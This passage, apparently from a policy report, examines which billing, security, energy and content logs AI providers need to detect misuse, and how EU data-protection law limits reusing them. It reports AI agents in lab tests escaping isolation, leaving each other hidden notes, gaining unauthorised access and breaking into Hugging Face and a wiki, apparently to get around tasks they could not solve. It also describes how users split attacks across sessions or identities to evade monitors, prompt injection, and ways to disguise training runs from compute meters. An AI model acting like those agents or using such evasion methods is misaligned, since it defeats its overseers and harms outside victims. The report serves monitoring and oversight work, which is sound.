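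Disguising a training run usually slows it down or requires more computation. The four strategies that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69%. The best disguise against the building meter varied the amount of work in each cycle. It didn't slow the chips down, but in a small experiment the model needed 93% more computation to learn as much. Over a full day, the meter still detected 87% of runs disguised this way. Operators with enough money could instead install batteries to even out the load, and some may do so anyway to protect the grid.

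False alarms could be a bigger problem than disguises. Large batches of ordinary inference can also have a regular cycle, so the building meter may flag a company that hasn't trained a model. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. If that rate held for each of 16,000 chips, inspectors would get about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

The reference recording is another weak point. When Kimpson used a recording that was incomplete in one particular way, the monitor missed all 188 hidden training episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Adding 18 short samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work completely hid one kind of training. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds, but that test did not expose the 18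 added samples.

The usefulness of these readings also depends on who controls the sensor. Chip counters suit a cloud host that wants to check on a customer, because the customer can't alter the host's readings. They are much less useful to a regulator checking on the company that owns the chips, because the company could replay old readings from innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator would need tamper-resistant counters, signed transmissions and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the tamper-resistant counters and attested monitoring firmware needed for this do not yet exist. An external probe avoids the problem but requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

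All four methods were built to detect whether a chip is training a model, and they are of little use against misuse by customers. Dana's request for a program that defeats a login check, the dating-app personas, and the distillers' millions of questions to Claude were all inference. Their power draw looks like that of any other use of the model.

### Reporting by cloud hosts

A government that wants to know about large training runs could ask cloud hosts to report them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that a host can already make a rough guess about a workload from billing data. The host could also ask large customers to declare what they are running and compare their declarations with its records. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list signs of frontier training that a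 host might look for, including the number of chips, steady use near peak speed and characteristic patterns of communication between chips.

The United States nearly adopted such a system. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud hosts, and the department published a draft in January 2024. The draft would have required US hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later, although the identity checks were based on an order from January 2021.

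One objection is that customers can split their work among hosts. If the 90-day run used five hosts with 3,200 chips each, each host would perform 9.8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. Training across distant data centres is harder but possible. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that such splitting is detectable, provided every host can reliably classify the work on its own chips. Somebody would also have to combine the hosts' reports, which would create a central record of who is training what.

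Reporting would also miss companies that own their data centres, including some of the largest AI developers, so the burden would fall mainly on smaller firms that rent. Distillation further weakens the case for reporting, since a company that trains its model on another model's answers may need less computation to reach the same ability.

Hosts and regulators would probably disagree about how many customers to flag. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false positives, while a host would want to avoid accusing legitimate customers. A host may also compete with its customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and develop their own models, so a customer might reasonably worry about a rule that requires these hosts to study its training runs more closely.

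These objections are strongest against detailed monitoring. A report containing only a customer's name, its number of chips and the dates would use information the host already has for billing, and would be enough for a regulator to start asking questions. For more detailed checks, O'Gara and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which protected hardware lets a customer prove a specific fact about its workload without showing anyone its code or data.

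### Trade secrets, security and personal data

Much of this data concerns no identifiable person, so the main risk of exposing it is often to a company's trade secrets or a country's security. A rival that knew when 16,000 chips started running in step could guess when the company's next model would be ready. A foreign government could learn how much computing power a country has, where it is and which sites matter most.

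Sensors intended for oversight could expose what a developer most wants to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design of neural networks and even their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The detector barely lost accuracy when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. Inspectors could therefore discard most of the detail at the probe, though nobody has shown that this would keep the design and weights secret.

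Confidentiality rules for companies also work differently from privacy rules for people. The European Commission holds energy figures for individual data centres and, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models. Data protection law would usually not prevent the AI Office from obtaining those figures, because they describe a building rather than a person. The operator would have to rely on the confidentiality provisions in the energy regulation. The stakes are low here, since the AI Office could learn very little from a yearly total.

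Hardware data becomes personal when someone can link it to a person. The power record for rack 14 combines the work of many customers, and even a reading for Larkfield's share alone would describe a company rather than a person. But if Dana rented one chip in her own name for a project at home, the host's record of when that chip was busy would show when she worked, much as a household smart meter can show when people are at home. In a large data centre, a log that assigns jobs to machines can also make power readings personal, because it connects an anonymous reading to an account and sometimes to an employee.

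Very detailed hardware traces can reveal what somebody wrote. Many large models send each piece of text through only some of their internal parts, called experts. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of experts the model used. A trace that detailed would need the same protection as the prompt.

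## What misuse detection needs from logs

Energy records reveal little about misuse by customers or misbehaviour by AI agents, so detecting either depends on the other records. A provider needs very little from those records to judge a single request, but may need nearly everything in them to reconstruct an incident from two months ago.

### Judging one request

A provider can check each request as it arrives. The classifier that scores the request needs the full text of the prompt, and often of the reply, but only until the reply has been sent. Nobody has to read the text unless the provider wants a person to confirm the score, and the provider needs the account ID only if it acts against the account. These checks are compatible with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI says its existing safety systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually.

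Such checks work well when the harm is visible in the text. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated cyberattacks carried out with AI agents. Their ordinary monitor, a language model that reads one conversation at a time, caught essentially every attack contained in a single conversation, at a false positive rate of about 5% of sessions.

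Earlier records might help distinguish Dana from a thief who sent the same words, which even a better classifier couldn't do. If requests using Larkfield's key have contained the same source code and come from the same office for eight months, Dana is probably an engineer. A provider that keeps no history loses evidence that could clear people as well as evidence against them.

### Linking requests in a session

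A session is a continuous exchange in which the model has access to the earlier turns. Within one session, a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. A monitor needs the text of all the earlier turns, in order, to recognise the overall aim. It may not need a stored log, because each new request usually includes the earlier turns. The provider can check them again each time and discard them when the session ends. Software can do the checking, and a person needs to see only the sessions it flags.

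A flag also has to come at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. It defined a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and mails out the stolen passwords at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a user who has done nothing wrong yet, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late to protect the victims.

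The monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones, scoring 0.95 on split-up tasks (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm inside the window on these tasks. A monitor with a high detection score can therefore help a provider ban an account afterwards without preventing the harm.

### Linking sessions and accounts

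If a user opens a new session for each step of an attack, the model can't see the earlier steps, so the provider has to find them in stored records. It needs account IDs, payment details, network addresses, devices and times to connect the sessions, as in the distillation cases. It also needs the text, or something derived from it, to see what the steps accomplish together. The provider has to keep these records for as long as the attack lasts, which could be days or months. Software can search them, but a provider will probably want a person to read the few cases that could lead to a ban.

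Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether splitting a task across sessions helps an attacker. They tried to get nine models to produce the parts of a phishing kit and the instructions for an incendiary weapon. The average success rate was 18.7% with all the steps in one prompt, 26% with the steps spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with a new session for each step. Splitting made little difference with some models.

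Several groups have measured how much extra history helps a detector:

| Test | With less history | With more history | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman | 44.6% of attacks caught, reading each session alone | 75.0%, combining one user's sessions | 4% and 5% of flags wrong |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | 75.0%, reading each conversation alone | 81.1 to 87.2%, comparing accounts | 2.7% and 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations flagged |
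| Brown and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | 55%, reading each conversation alone | 65.8%, comparing accounts | 1.5% of harmless conversations flagged in both cases |
| Liao and colleagues | 52% of harmful queries caught, with one related query | 74%, with five related queries | 8% and 9% of flags wrong |

The methods differ in what they store. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, checks the model's replies against a list of potentially harmful capabilities, records which ones each session has supplied, and combines these records for each user. Brown and colleagues' monitor scores each request, groups it with similar requests from other accounts, and occasionally sends a suspicious group to a language model for closer reading. This requires comparing every customer's traffic with that of other customers, but it adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

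Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a search tool to find earlier queries that serve the same aim even when their subjects differ. For example, questions about ticket security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale sites could all help someone sell fake concert tickets, but they could also come from four people with innocent purposes. Liao and colleagues warn that combining unrelated queries could block innocent users, and that a provider would have to keep and search sensitive histories. When they hid the queries among 50,000 others and added deliberately similar ones, the tools they compared ranked a related query first for only 51 to 62% of harmful queries.

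No amount of stored text can reliably link accounts that share nothing. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sends each step through a fresh identity and combines the answers elsewhere. The paper assumes an ideal defender with the complete history of requests, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each answer makes possible. Even this defender can't know whether three answers went to one attacker or to three unrelated people, because the provider's records are identical in both cases.

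The ideal defender still has some chance if ordinary users keep long-lived accounts, because an attacker's new accounts then stand out. That chance disappears once the attacker can retry after being blocked. Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on 91 tasks. None stopped the attacks while blocking no more than 1% of similar harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. A provider facing such an attacker would need stronger evidence of identity, which intrudes on privacy in a different way from keeping prompts.

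*Real campaigns*

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators' software split the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

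Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The logs showed thousands of requests at peak times, at several operations per second, and much more data going in than text coming out. Request counts and token totals in a billing system would show the same pattern, but a company summarising its archives would also produce it. Anthropic probably needed the logged text to identify the victims and warn them. It spent ten days mapping the campaign after detecting it, but doesn't give a start date, so outsiders can't calculate how late the detection was.

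Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes another case, in which a criminal used Claude's coding agent for data theft and extortion. The Hacker News (2025) dates the operation to July 2025 and reports at least 17 targets, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 and victims within roughly the month before publication. The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that gave Claude the same background in every interaction. A check on a single request could therefore have used that background as well as the immediate task, although an attacker can write such instructions to look like authorised security work.

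Even a provider that links sessions well may detect an intruder too late to protect the first victim. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a breach of a software company in which the intruder went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another breach, the intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Linking sessions over several weeks could still protect the organisations that the same intruder attacks next.

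### Following an AI agent's actions

An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reads the results before taking its next step. A useful log contains each tool call, the result, the time, the credentials the agent used and the limits of its task. The model's written reasoning can also help. The provider or the business running the agent needs this log during the task and afterwards, at least until someone has reviewed any alarms. Much of the log is customer content, because a tool result may be an email or a patient's file.

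Logs need to record the agent's actions as well as its inputs. Pramod and colleagues tested prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The harmful and harmless transcripts contained the same planted instruction and differed only in whether the agent followed it. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, little better than guessing, while monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99.

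OpenAI already uses software to read this kind of record. According to AiNews, its monitor reads an agent's whole session, including its reasoning and tool results, and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. It alerts safety and security staff to possible problems. That is fast for a review, though still much slower than an agent that can run several commands a second.

Detection can come late when the evidence is in several logs, as an incident in 2026 shows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in the company's own training and test runs that were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet. The agents left one another messages on an internal software server, found ways onto the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

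| Date in 2026 | Event in OpenAI's timeline | Days before the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents | 68 |
| May 26 | An agent gains unintended internet access | 54 |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the software server | 23 |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's machines | 8 |
| July 19 | An alert flags unusual identity-related API calls | 0 |

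The alert that started the main investigation came from credential activity, which belongs in a security log. But the agents' reasoning was much more explicit. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope." Automated reading of that text might have raised an alarm days earlier. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public systems have, and now plans to use much more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning.

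An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to a server failure in early July didn't know how significant this was, so missing records weren't the main problem. They rebuilt the server, and the agents soon created another message board. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's alert. CTech cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after that disclosure, and adds that OpenAI has disputed unspecified parts of the report.

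These logs came from OpenAI's own tests, so reading them closely would have had little or no effect on its customers' privacy. The incident is a good argument for monitoring a company's internal agents in detail, but much weaker evidence for storing prompts from companies like Larkfield.

### Reconstructing an incident

Investigating misuse after the fact means finding out what happened, in what order, and who was affected. Investigators need complete records rather than a sample, and usually need content too. They also need shared IDs and reliable clocks to join one log to another. The records must survive from the first relevant event until the investigation ends, and people have to read at least some of them.

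OpenAI combined its agents' messages, reasoning and actions with their test results. It found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident came from a group of 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had evidently kept looking for a way around tasks they couldn't do. Neither the messages nor the test results alone would have shown this. OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident, so the monitor's success in reviewing old logs doesn't show that it would have caught the agents at the time.

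If OpenAI had deleted everything after 30 days, the notes from May 12 and the record of internet access from May 26 would have been gone by the time of the alert. The administrator access from June 26 would still have been on record. Investigators could probably have explained the break-in but not how the agents had learned to cooperate.

A search of complete logs can still miss incidents. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company found them by scanning 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a fourth incident. CTech quotes Anthropic as admitting that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

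The most useful log sometimes belongs to a third party. OpenAI's agents also took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits, with activity going back to mid-May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so counting edits would have exposed the change without anyone reading them.

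Investigators may also have little time. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the most severe. A log that takes a month to search is of limited use in meeting these deadlines. Outsiders who want to learn from an incident often have to rely on a short public summary. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and notes that limited information made many of them harder to assess.

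### Ten million accounts and 100 abusers

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people seriously misusing its models. A detector that catches 99% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 abusive accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly 1 in 100 flagged accounts would belong to an abuser.

The provider can't reasonably ban all 10,099 accounts. It needs more information about each one, and the fields that triggered the flag are unlikely to provide it. If an account was flagged for unusual hours and a jump in volume, rechecking them won't clear it. The provider could ask for proof of identity or an explanation, but the prompts are often the quickest evidence to check. A detector that uses only metadata can therefore create a need for content, and a provider that has already deleted the content may have to choose between acting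 on a weak signal and doing nothing.

A second check can reduce the number of false flags greatly. Suppose software reads the flagged accounts' prompts, correctly confirms 95% of the abusers and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent customers:

| Stage | Abusers | Innocent accounts | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
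| After the second check, with a 1% error rate | 94 | about 100 | 48% |
| After the second check, with a 10% error rate | 94 | about 1,000 | 9% |

The last row may be more realistic than the one above it. The people the first detector flags aren't typical customers, and many of them will be security engineers like Dana, whose legitimate work involves prompts that look suspicious. A second classifier trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistakes as the first. One that used different evidence, such as whether the code under attack belongs to the customer, would help more.

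The second check also reduces how much people have to read. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all 10,099 flagged accounts by hand would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person. Reviewing the 194 accounts left after a second check with a 1% error rate would take about 32 hours. But software would still have scanned the prompts of about 10,000 innocent customers. How intrusive this is depends partly on what the software stores and who can see the results.

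Published detectors have much higher error rates than the imaginary one. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. If those rates applied to accounts, the provider would find about 66 abusers and wrongly flag 147,000 customers. The number of customers wrongly flagged could be even higher, since most have more than one conversation. Someone with 20 harmless conversations would have about a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

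Isak and Dressman's results show how misleading a balanced test can be. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but the published percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet wrongly flagged six of the harmless cases, or 3.6%. At the same rates, Magnet would produce about 357,000 false flags and 75 correct ones among 10 million accounts.

Nobody outside the providers knows the true number of abusers. Anthropic based one study on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so confirmed cases at one company can number in the hundreds a year. That figure doesn't show how many abusers the company missed or how many innocent customers its detectors flagged.

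### What a 30-day window can hold

Suppose an attacker needs five answers and asks for them on days 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The provider deletes each request after 30 days. When the fifth request arrives, the first has already been deleted, so the provider never holds more than four at once.

To hold *n* requests that come *g* days apart, a window must last at least (*n* − 1) × *g* days. For five requests 10 days apart, that is 4 × 10 = 40 days. A 30-day window can hold all five only if the gaps are 7.5 days or shorter. Extending the window to 40 days would catch this attacker, but not one who waited 11 days between requests. Since providers publish their retention periods, a patient attacker can plan around them.

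The provider could instead delete the text after 30 days and keep a small risk score for 90. Suppose each of the five requests scores 0.2, and the provider investigates when an account's total reaches 0.9:

| Day | Requests still stored | Total if scores expire with the text | Total if scores last 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
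| 40 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The longer-lived score triggers an investigation on day 40, but by then the reviewer can read only four of the five requests. The provider could solve this by preserving an account's text at a lower threshold. If that threshold were 0.5, it would preserve the text on day 20, when the first request was still available. It would then keep old prompts for a limited number of accounts instead of for everyone, though some of those accounts would belong to innocent customers.

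Simply adding up a user's scores can flag someone just for asking questions regularly. If Dana asks one security question a week and each scores 0.2, her total over 90 days is about 2.6, almost three times the threshold. Isak and Dressman also argue that a single score discards too much information, because an answer that looks harmless may become important only when the user later obtains a matching part.

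Magnet's alternative is a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each capability. The attacker's five different requests would set five entries to yes, while Dana's repeated questions about login checks might set only one. A list of 64 capabilities takes 8 bytes per account, or 80 megabytes for 10 million accounts, so storage cost is no obstacle to keeping such lists for years.

But small records can still be sensitive, and Magnet's entries never reset. Over a year, Larkfield might reasonably ask for a login page, software that sends email and a password-reset message, which are also parts of a phishing kit. If the provider had deleted the original text, Larkfield would struggle to prove that its requests were harmless. The method also recognises only attacks that experts have broken into parts in advance, and Isak and Dressman didn't test attackers who spread their work over several accounts.

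### Are single-request checks insufficient?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that some misuse is visible only across several requests. Anthropic also says that analysing each interaction separately and immediately discarding the data is "not sufficient." It used this argument to justify keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days, a policy it introduced for its most capable models in June 2026, including for business customers who had zero data retention (ZDR).

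Every comparison in the table of detectors shows a gain from extra history, and some gains are large. In Isak and Dressman's test, checking each request separately missed more than half of the attacks. These results make it hard to defend the view that a provider can find all serious misuse by looking at one request at a time.

It is less certain whether this justifies keeping everyone's text for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives three examples of threats that require a wider view: state-sponsored espionage, data extortion, and repeated attempts to get past a safeguard with hundreds of slightly different prompts. A provider could detect many of the repeated attempts by counting how often its classifier blocks each account, without keeping the prompts. The espionage campaign showed unusual volume and speed, which metadata also records. Text would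 help confirm all three, but the provider might need to keep it only after one of these signals appears.

The advantage of history also narrowed, though it persisted, as Brown and colleagues added more harmless traffic to their tests. They used at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas the example of 10 million accounts has about 100,000 innocent accounts for each abuser. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries (2025)*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that split-up requests could often still get past a monitor that read across conversations.

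Anthropic's September 2026 report covers eight months of notable misuse, but only one case, which concerned distillation, involved the models subject to the new retention rule. These models have stronger safeguards, which could explain why there weren't more. The published cases therefore don't show what Anthropic gained by ending zero data retention for these models.

Neither company has published how many cases it catches through 30-day retention that immediate checks would miss. There are also no public figures for how that number would change with 7 or 90 days, how often a compact score would have been enough, or how many innocent customers' prompts reviewers read for each confirmed abuser. Liao and colleagues point out that even estimating how common these split-up attacks are would require private production logs.

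The providers could answer much of this with records they already have. They could rerun their detectors on confirmed cases with no history, 7 days of history and 30 days of history, and publish the detection rates and false flags for each. The results would omit abusers whom nobody has caught, but they would show whether storing logs for 30 days instead of 7 makes much difference.

### Which records each task needs

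Content logs here include the abuse-monitoring log and, for agents, the record of tool calls, results and reasoning.

| Task | Billing record | Security log | Energy record | Content log | Who reads the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one request | Not needed | Account or key ID, to act on a flag | Not useful | Prompt and reply, until the reply is sent | Software; a person to confirm a flag |
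| Linking requests in a session | Not needed | Session ID and times | Not useful | All earlier turns, until the session ends | Software; a person for flagged sessions |
| Linking sessions and accounts | Payment details and token counts | Network addresses, devices and times | Not useful | Text, or scores and capability lists made from it, for weeks or months | Software; reviewers for a small share of accounts |
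| Following an agent's actions | Token counts, to spot sudden jumps | Credentials used and changes to permissions | Not useful | Tool calls, results and reasoning, until someone has reviewed any alarms | Software during the task; security staff after an alarm |
| Reconstructing an incident | Totals, to check for missing records | Full history of sign-ins, keys and permissions | Occasionally, to time an unplanned job | All relevant text and actions, from the first event until the investigation ends | Investigators, sometimes from outside the company |

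## The legal test for reusing a log

The law can forbid a provider from using a log to catch misuse, even if the log would help. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider has to answer five questions before it reuses a log: whether the log contains personal data, what purpose the provider stated when it collected the data, whether the new purpose is compatible with that one, whether the provider has a legal basis, and whether it needs every field and for how long. The GDPR protects Dana and the two patients in the examples below because Larkfield and the clinics it serves are in Ireland.

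### Personal data and stated purposes

The GDPR covers information about an identifiable living person, so it applies to a token count attached to Dana's own API key but not to the monthly total for Larkfield, which is a company. Removing Dana's name doesn't change this if the provider can look up whose key it is. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that even a changing network address can be personal data for a website operator that has a lawful way to find out who was using it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the code but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. If an AI provider gave a university a log without IDs, the GDPR might therefore apply to the provider's copy but not to the university's.

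The provider must state its purposes by the time it collects the data. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*, written by the EU's national data protection regulators, warns that "IT-security purposes" will usually be too vague without more detail. A provider whose notice mentions only security probably can't rely on that word to justify searching token counts for signs of weapons research.

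A notice might instead say that the provider uses token counts to bill customers and to find stolen keys. Searching for stolen keys would then be an original purpose, so no compatibility test would be needed. This gives companies a reason to write long notices. But the Working Party tells regulators to consider what a reasonable person in the customer's position would expect, not just what the notice says, and careful legal drafting doesn't make a surprising use legitimate.

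The opinion interprets the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. It is still useful because the GDPR kept the rule's wording and added a list of factors much like the one the Working Party recommended.

### Compatibility and the Digi ruling

The Working Party points out that legislators chose a double negative, banning incompatible uses instead of requiring compatible ones, apparently to leave some flexibility. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors to weigh:

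- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the people concerned and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data);
- the nature of the data, especially if it concerns health or criminal offences;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

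The list isn't exhaustive, and its factors have no set weights. A provider can skip the comparison if the people concerned consent, or if a necessary and proportionate law provides for the reuse, as a law on mandatory logging might.

Two of the Working Party's examples resemble misuse screening. In one, a supermarket searches its loyalty-card data for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food, and sends them health leaflets for a government campaign. The Working Party sees strong signs of incompatibility because customers wouldn't expect the search, supermarkets have no formal role in public health, and leaflets in the shop would be less intrusive. In the other, a vehicle registry gives a manufacturer the addresses of people whose cars have a dangerous fault. This is likely to be compatible because the owners benefit and a contract bars the manufacturer from using the addresses for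 anything else.

Like the car manufacturer, an AI provider looking for misuse is trying to prevent harm from its own product. But the recall protects the people whose addresses the manufacturer gets from the registry. Misuse screening searches the logs of customers who have done nothing wrong, and it mostly protects other people.

The leading judgment concerns the Hungarian internet and television company Digi. In April 2018, after a server failure, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the errors but forgot to delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an ethical hacker got into the database and told the company, which reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000), and Digi challenged the decision in court.

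The Court of Justice of the EU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) treats anything an organisation does with data after collecting it, including copying it to another database, as further processing. According to the judgment, the Article 6(4) factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes. The judges saw such a link between Digi's database tests and its service to customers, because database errors could disrupt the service that customers had paid for. They left the final decision on compatibility to the Budapest court, but ruled that a company may not keep a test copy for longer than the tests and repairs require. They considered Digi's explanation that it had forgotten the copy irrelevant.

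*Digi* therefore gives a provider good support for reusing logs to repair or secure its service, but less for reusing them to police customers. Larkfield would expect its provider to investigate a fault that corrupts replies, and would benefit from the investigation. A search for customers who might be criminals is less closely connected to the service they bought.

### Legal basis, necessity and time

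The GDPR allows processing on six legal bases, including consent, a contract with the person and a legal obligation. For misuse detection, the realistic choice is usually another of the six, legitimate interests. The provider must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not override it. Those people also have a right to object.

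It isn't entirely clear whether a compatible reuse needs its own legal basis. According to Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, it doesn't. But the Article 29 Working Party considers both compatibility and a legal basis necessary, and the Court of Justice of the EU repeated in *Digi* that all processing must satisfy both sets of rules. A careful provider would document a legitimate interest anyway, because it would struggle to argue that searching for criminals is necessary to perform a contract with Dana. The Working Party also says that a new legal basis doesn't make reuse for an incompatible purpose lawful.

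Health data is a harder problem because Article 9 of the GDPR bans its use unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. The two patients' names and appointment times probably count as health data, since they show that each person was attending a clinic. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the ban can cover a whole data set if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection. Prompts mix the two in this way, so a provider that logs them in full may have an Article 9 problem even before it reuses the log.

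The last question applies to each field separately. A provider may need the key ID, the hour and the network address to notice a stolen key, but it doesn't need the title of the file Dana opened. Each purpose also has its own time limit. Tax law may require the provider to keep an invoice for years, but that doesn't entitle the provider to search it for misuse throughout those years. *Digi* confirms that lawful storage can become unlawful when the data is no longer necessary, and that the controller must be able to show that the data is still necessary.

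Before reusing the log, the provider must normally tell the people whose data is in it about the new purpose. It can easily tell Dana, but it has no contact with the patients.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It left the wording of Article 6(4) unchanged but would have changed other parts of the test. Under its new definition of personal data, data would not have been personal merely because someone could use it to identify an individual. Another amendment would have helped AI companies rely on legitimate interests.

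The member states' governments resisted much of this in the Council. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early Council text dropped two definitions that matter for logs, the new definition of personal data and a new definition of scientific research. The GDPR already treats research as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies proper safeguards, so a broad definition might have let a provider call the training of a misuse detector "research" and avoid the five factors.

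The Council changed its position on whether AI systems may rely on legitimate interest. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that governments opposed the article on legitimate interests, although the EU's data protection authorities had been willing to accept it with safeguards. A month later, Tar and Newman (2026) described a new draft that brought the idea back.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in *AI*, a statement issued two days later, that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking.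 It argues that the safeguards merely repeat companies' existing duties.

Even if noyb is right about the legal basis, compatibility is a separate requirement. A provider that wanted to train a detector on old prompts would still have to satisfy Article 6(4), unless the final text removed that requirement too.

None of this is law yet, so the provider still has to apply the GDPR as it stands. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a parliamentary draft from June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the European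 People's Party.

### Security as a legitimate interest

Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises processing personal data for network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include stopping unauthorised access, malicious code and attacks that overload a system. A provider looking for stolen API keys has a strong case under this recital.

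The case is weaker if the provider's own systems are safe and a customer is using the model to harm somebody else. Dana's program could defeat a login check at another company, so a provider might argue that it is protecting networks in general. That argument would hardly apply to a customer who asks for help with a pathogen. Preventing that harm may still be a legitimate interest, but the provider has to justify it without relying on Recital 49. Recital 47 offers similar support for preventing fraud, which would fit the dating-app case. Under Recital 50, a company may report possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases, which is much narrower than giving them a continuous feed of everyone's logs.

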